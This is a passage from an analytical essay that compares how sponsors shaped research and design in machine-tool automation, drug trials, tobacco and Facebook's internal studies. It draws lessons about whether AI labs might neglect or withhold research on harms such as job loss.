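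Those manufacturers had no Air Force contracts but still bought numerical control. I think this counts against Noble's view that record-playback was an equally good design, though by then numerical control had benefited from years of military money and cheaper electronics. It also supports his view that the Air Force made the American machines expensive and complicated. For AI, this suggests that large early customers may have more influence on how a technology works, who can afford it and who gives the instructions than on whether it exists.

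Boustan and colleagues found that American industries more exposed to numerical control between 1970 and 2010 became more productive and employed fewer production workers. Union members mostly kept their jobs, men who left metalworking found work in other industries, and some workers went back to college. The study measures exposure using machine exports from other countries, so conditions in American factories are less likely to explain the results.

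The effect on public trust may have lasted longer. *The Political Fallout of Machine Tool Automation in the Mid-20th-Century United States* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2024) reports that workers more exposed to the machines had less confidence in American institutions and identified less with the Democratic Party. In the South, fewer people voted, and more of those who did chose third-party candidates. If AI has a similar effect, people may direct much of their anger at governments and parties instead of the labs, which would give the labs less reason to worry about it.

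### When the seller pays for the study

Health research provides the best measurements of how a sponsor affects what scientists find. This effect is hard to isolate because companies and universities usually study different things. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs with and without funding from the drug's manufacturer.

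Drugs looked substantially more effective in trials funded by their own manufacturers. ScienceBlog gives the example of Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, which beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Differences in dosage, trial length and patients explained little of the overall gap. Much of it came from publication bias, in which companies publish favorable results and leave others unpublished.

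Suppose a company runs ten honest trials comparing its drug with another that is equally good, and by chance its drug does slightly better in five of them. If it publishes only those five, doctors will see its drug win every time. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers announce a trial before they know the result, may prevent much of this bias.

The same problem could affect AI labs' research on risk. A lab might let its scientists study anything and still give a false picture by choosing which results to release. Counting published papers, as Strauss and colleagues did, can't distinguish a lab that withheld studies from one that never did them. A public list of the studies a lab had started, including work on jobs, would help outsiders tell the difference.

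Sponsors also seem to influence which questions researchers ask. According to the University of Sydney (2018), Alice Fabbri and her colleagues reviewed 36 articles on corporate influence and found 19 showing that industry favored research on things it could sell. Medical companies tended to fund work on drugs and devices. Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* reports that food companies tended to fund work on single nutrients instead of whole diets, because a company can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it.

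*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri's group, which examined projects that food companies sponsored. About 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of illness, and 10% looked at highly processed food. Exercise matters to health, so each project may have been sound, but together they would still draw attention away from what the sponsors sold. An AI lab could do something similar by funding many studies of how workers can retrain and few of how much its customers cut hiring.

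The evidence that funding shapes which questions researchers ask is weaker than Oostrom's evidence that it shapes results. A drug company knows about drugs, so it would probably fund drug research even if it didn't want to influence anyone. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found no significant distortion of university research. It adds that many studies on both sides rely on interviews, and that researchers may not notice what has influenced them.

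From the 1950s, tobacco companies gave universities large sums through an industry research council, and much of the research they funded looked at causes of disease other than smoking. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. The company made him withdraw a paper on the subject and closed his laboratory in 1984.

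The public learned how tobacco companies shaped research mainly because governments and smokers sued them. The lawsuits of the 1990s led to the release of more than 70 million pages of internal documents, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of research funding by the alcohol industry. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* argues that without those pages nobody could examine how the companies shaped scientific results. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years.

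Tobacco companies suppressed research that would have put off their customers. A study of lost jobs probably wouldn't put off an AI lab's business customers. A closer comparison would be research showing that a lab's agents make a customer's staff less competent, since the customer might then stop paying.

### Research that Facebook kept to itself

Facebook earned about 98% of its revenue from advertising in 2020. It made more money when people spent more time on its apps, so research showing that heavy use harmed people directly threatened the business. The company still employed many social scientists to look for such harm, partly because it needed to know why users were unhappy.

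In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left the company. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied to girls who already had such concerns. It added that on the 11 other issues the slide covered, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

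The reply was partly fair, because asking teenagers how an app affects them can't establish what it does to them, and some of the studies were small. But Facebook kept the research private while its executives told Congress and the public that the evidence was mixed, so outside scientists couldn't point out the studies' weaknesses or improve on them.

Other documents show more clearly how growth affected decisions. In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favor posts that drew comments and reactions. Its own researchers later warned that this rewarded angry and misleading posts, and they proposed a fix. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, didn't want to apply the fix broadly if it meant a material loss of the interactions the company was trying to increase.

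Facebook also ran an experiment in 2020 in which people gave up the platform for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings that Reuters described in November 2025. The company ended the project without publishing it. Facebook's parent company, Meta, says the study was flawed because people who expected to feel better without Facebook did feel better.

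That objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to an experiment that outside economists published in 2020. Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid a random group of users to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their well-being improved slightly. A leading economics journal still published the finding, so Facebook could have published its own result along with its doubts.

The evidence that growth influenced what Facebook did with its research is fairly strong, because some of it comes from managers' own words at the time. But the sample isn't random, because Haugen chose which documents to copy and lawyers suing Meta chose which ones to quote. A study that led Facebook to make a quiet improvement would be less likely to reach a newspaper.

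The public response led Facebook to pause its plans for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first articles, and dozens of states later sued. But The New York Times reported in October 2021 that the company had also restricted which employees could read internal discussions about safety. Companies that had never studied teenagers' mental health had no comparable findings to leak, so managers elsewhere may have concluded that it is safer not to do such research.

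AI labs face the same temptation to avoid studying harm, especially those with many consumer subscribers. If a lab found that some people became dependent on its chatbot, publishing the result could bring lawsuits, and so could hiding it. A rule that required every large lab to run and publish the same studies would remove the advantage of not looking. The history of social media is stronger evidence that revenue affects which risks companies study than the history of telephones or machine tools, but social media revenue came from attention rather than from replacing workers.

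### Where AI labs are different

The companies in these cases generally had to choose what to build, because a machine such as a lathe couldn't also design drugs. Labs that train general models have less of a choice, since the same model can do both commercial and scientific work. AlphaFold 2 was a specialized model that only predicted protein structures, and it cost roughly $1 million to train, by Dubach's figures. Dubach argues that scientific AI was short of researchers' attention, not money. But he wrote in April 2026, just before general models began solving famous problems in mathematics. Spending on a commercial model now takes less away from science than spending on numerical control took away from record-playback.

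The machine-tool case is less useful for predicting which abilities labs will neglect, because AI models are general. It may still be a good guide to how labs will package their models' abilities. A lab can sell the same model as an assistant that waits for a worker's instructions or as an agent that reports to the worker's manager, and customers' preferences could decide which version gets more attention.

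In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In contrast, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI, have warned publicly that AI could cause mass unemployment and much worse. They are unlikely to cover up the general danger as tobacco companies did, because they have already announced it.

Most of the AI founders' warnings concern future models, while Philip Morris and Facebook kept quiet about findings on products that people were already using. Anthropic's papers on slower hiring of young workers are therefore better evidence of openness than its chief executive's predictions. But even those papers concern a harm that Anthropic's business customers don't suffer.

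Anthropic's unusual ownership might protect unwelcome research, but Facebook's history gives reason to doubt it. Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, so other shareholders couldn't have forced him to put growth ahead of his researchers' advice. Founder control lets a company resist commercial pressure only if the founder wants to. Facebook had nothing like Anthropic's independent trust, but nobody outside Anthropic has seen that trust overrule a profitable decision.

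AI is also changing much faster than these older technologies did. AT&T needed almost 60 years to convert its whole network to dial telephones, and numerical control took about 20 years to spread beyond a few industries. Young women who would have become operators had time to train as typists instead. If AI takes over today's equivalents of both jobs within a few years, Feigenbaum and Gross's hopeful finding about new workers may not hold, though their findings about the operators who lost their jobs probably will.

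The speed also affects what outsiders can learn in time to act. DeNoble's laboratory closed in 1984, and he told Congress about it ten years later, in 1994. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, both the company and ChatGPT were less than ten years old.
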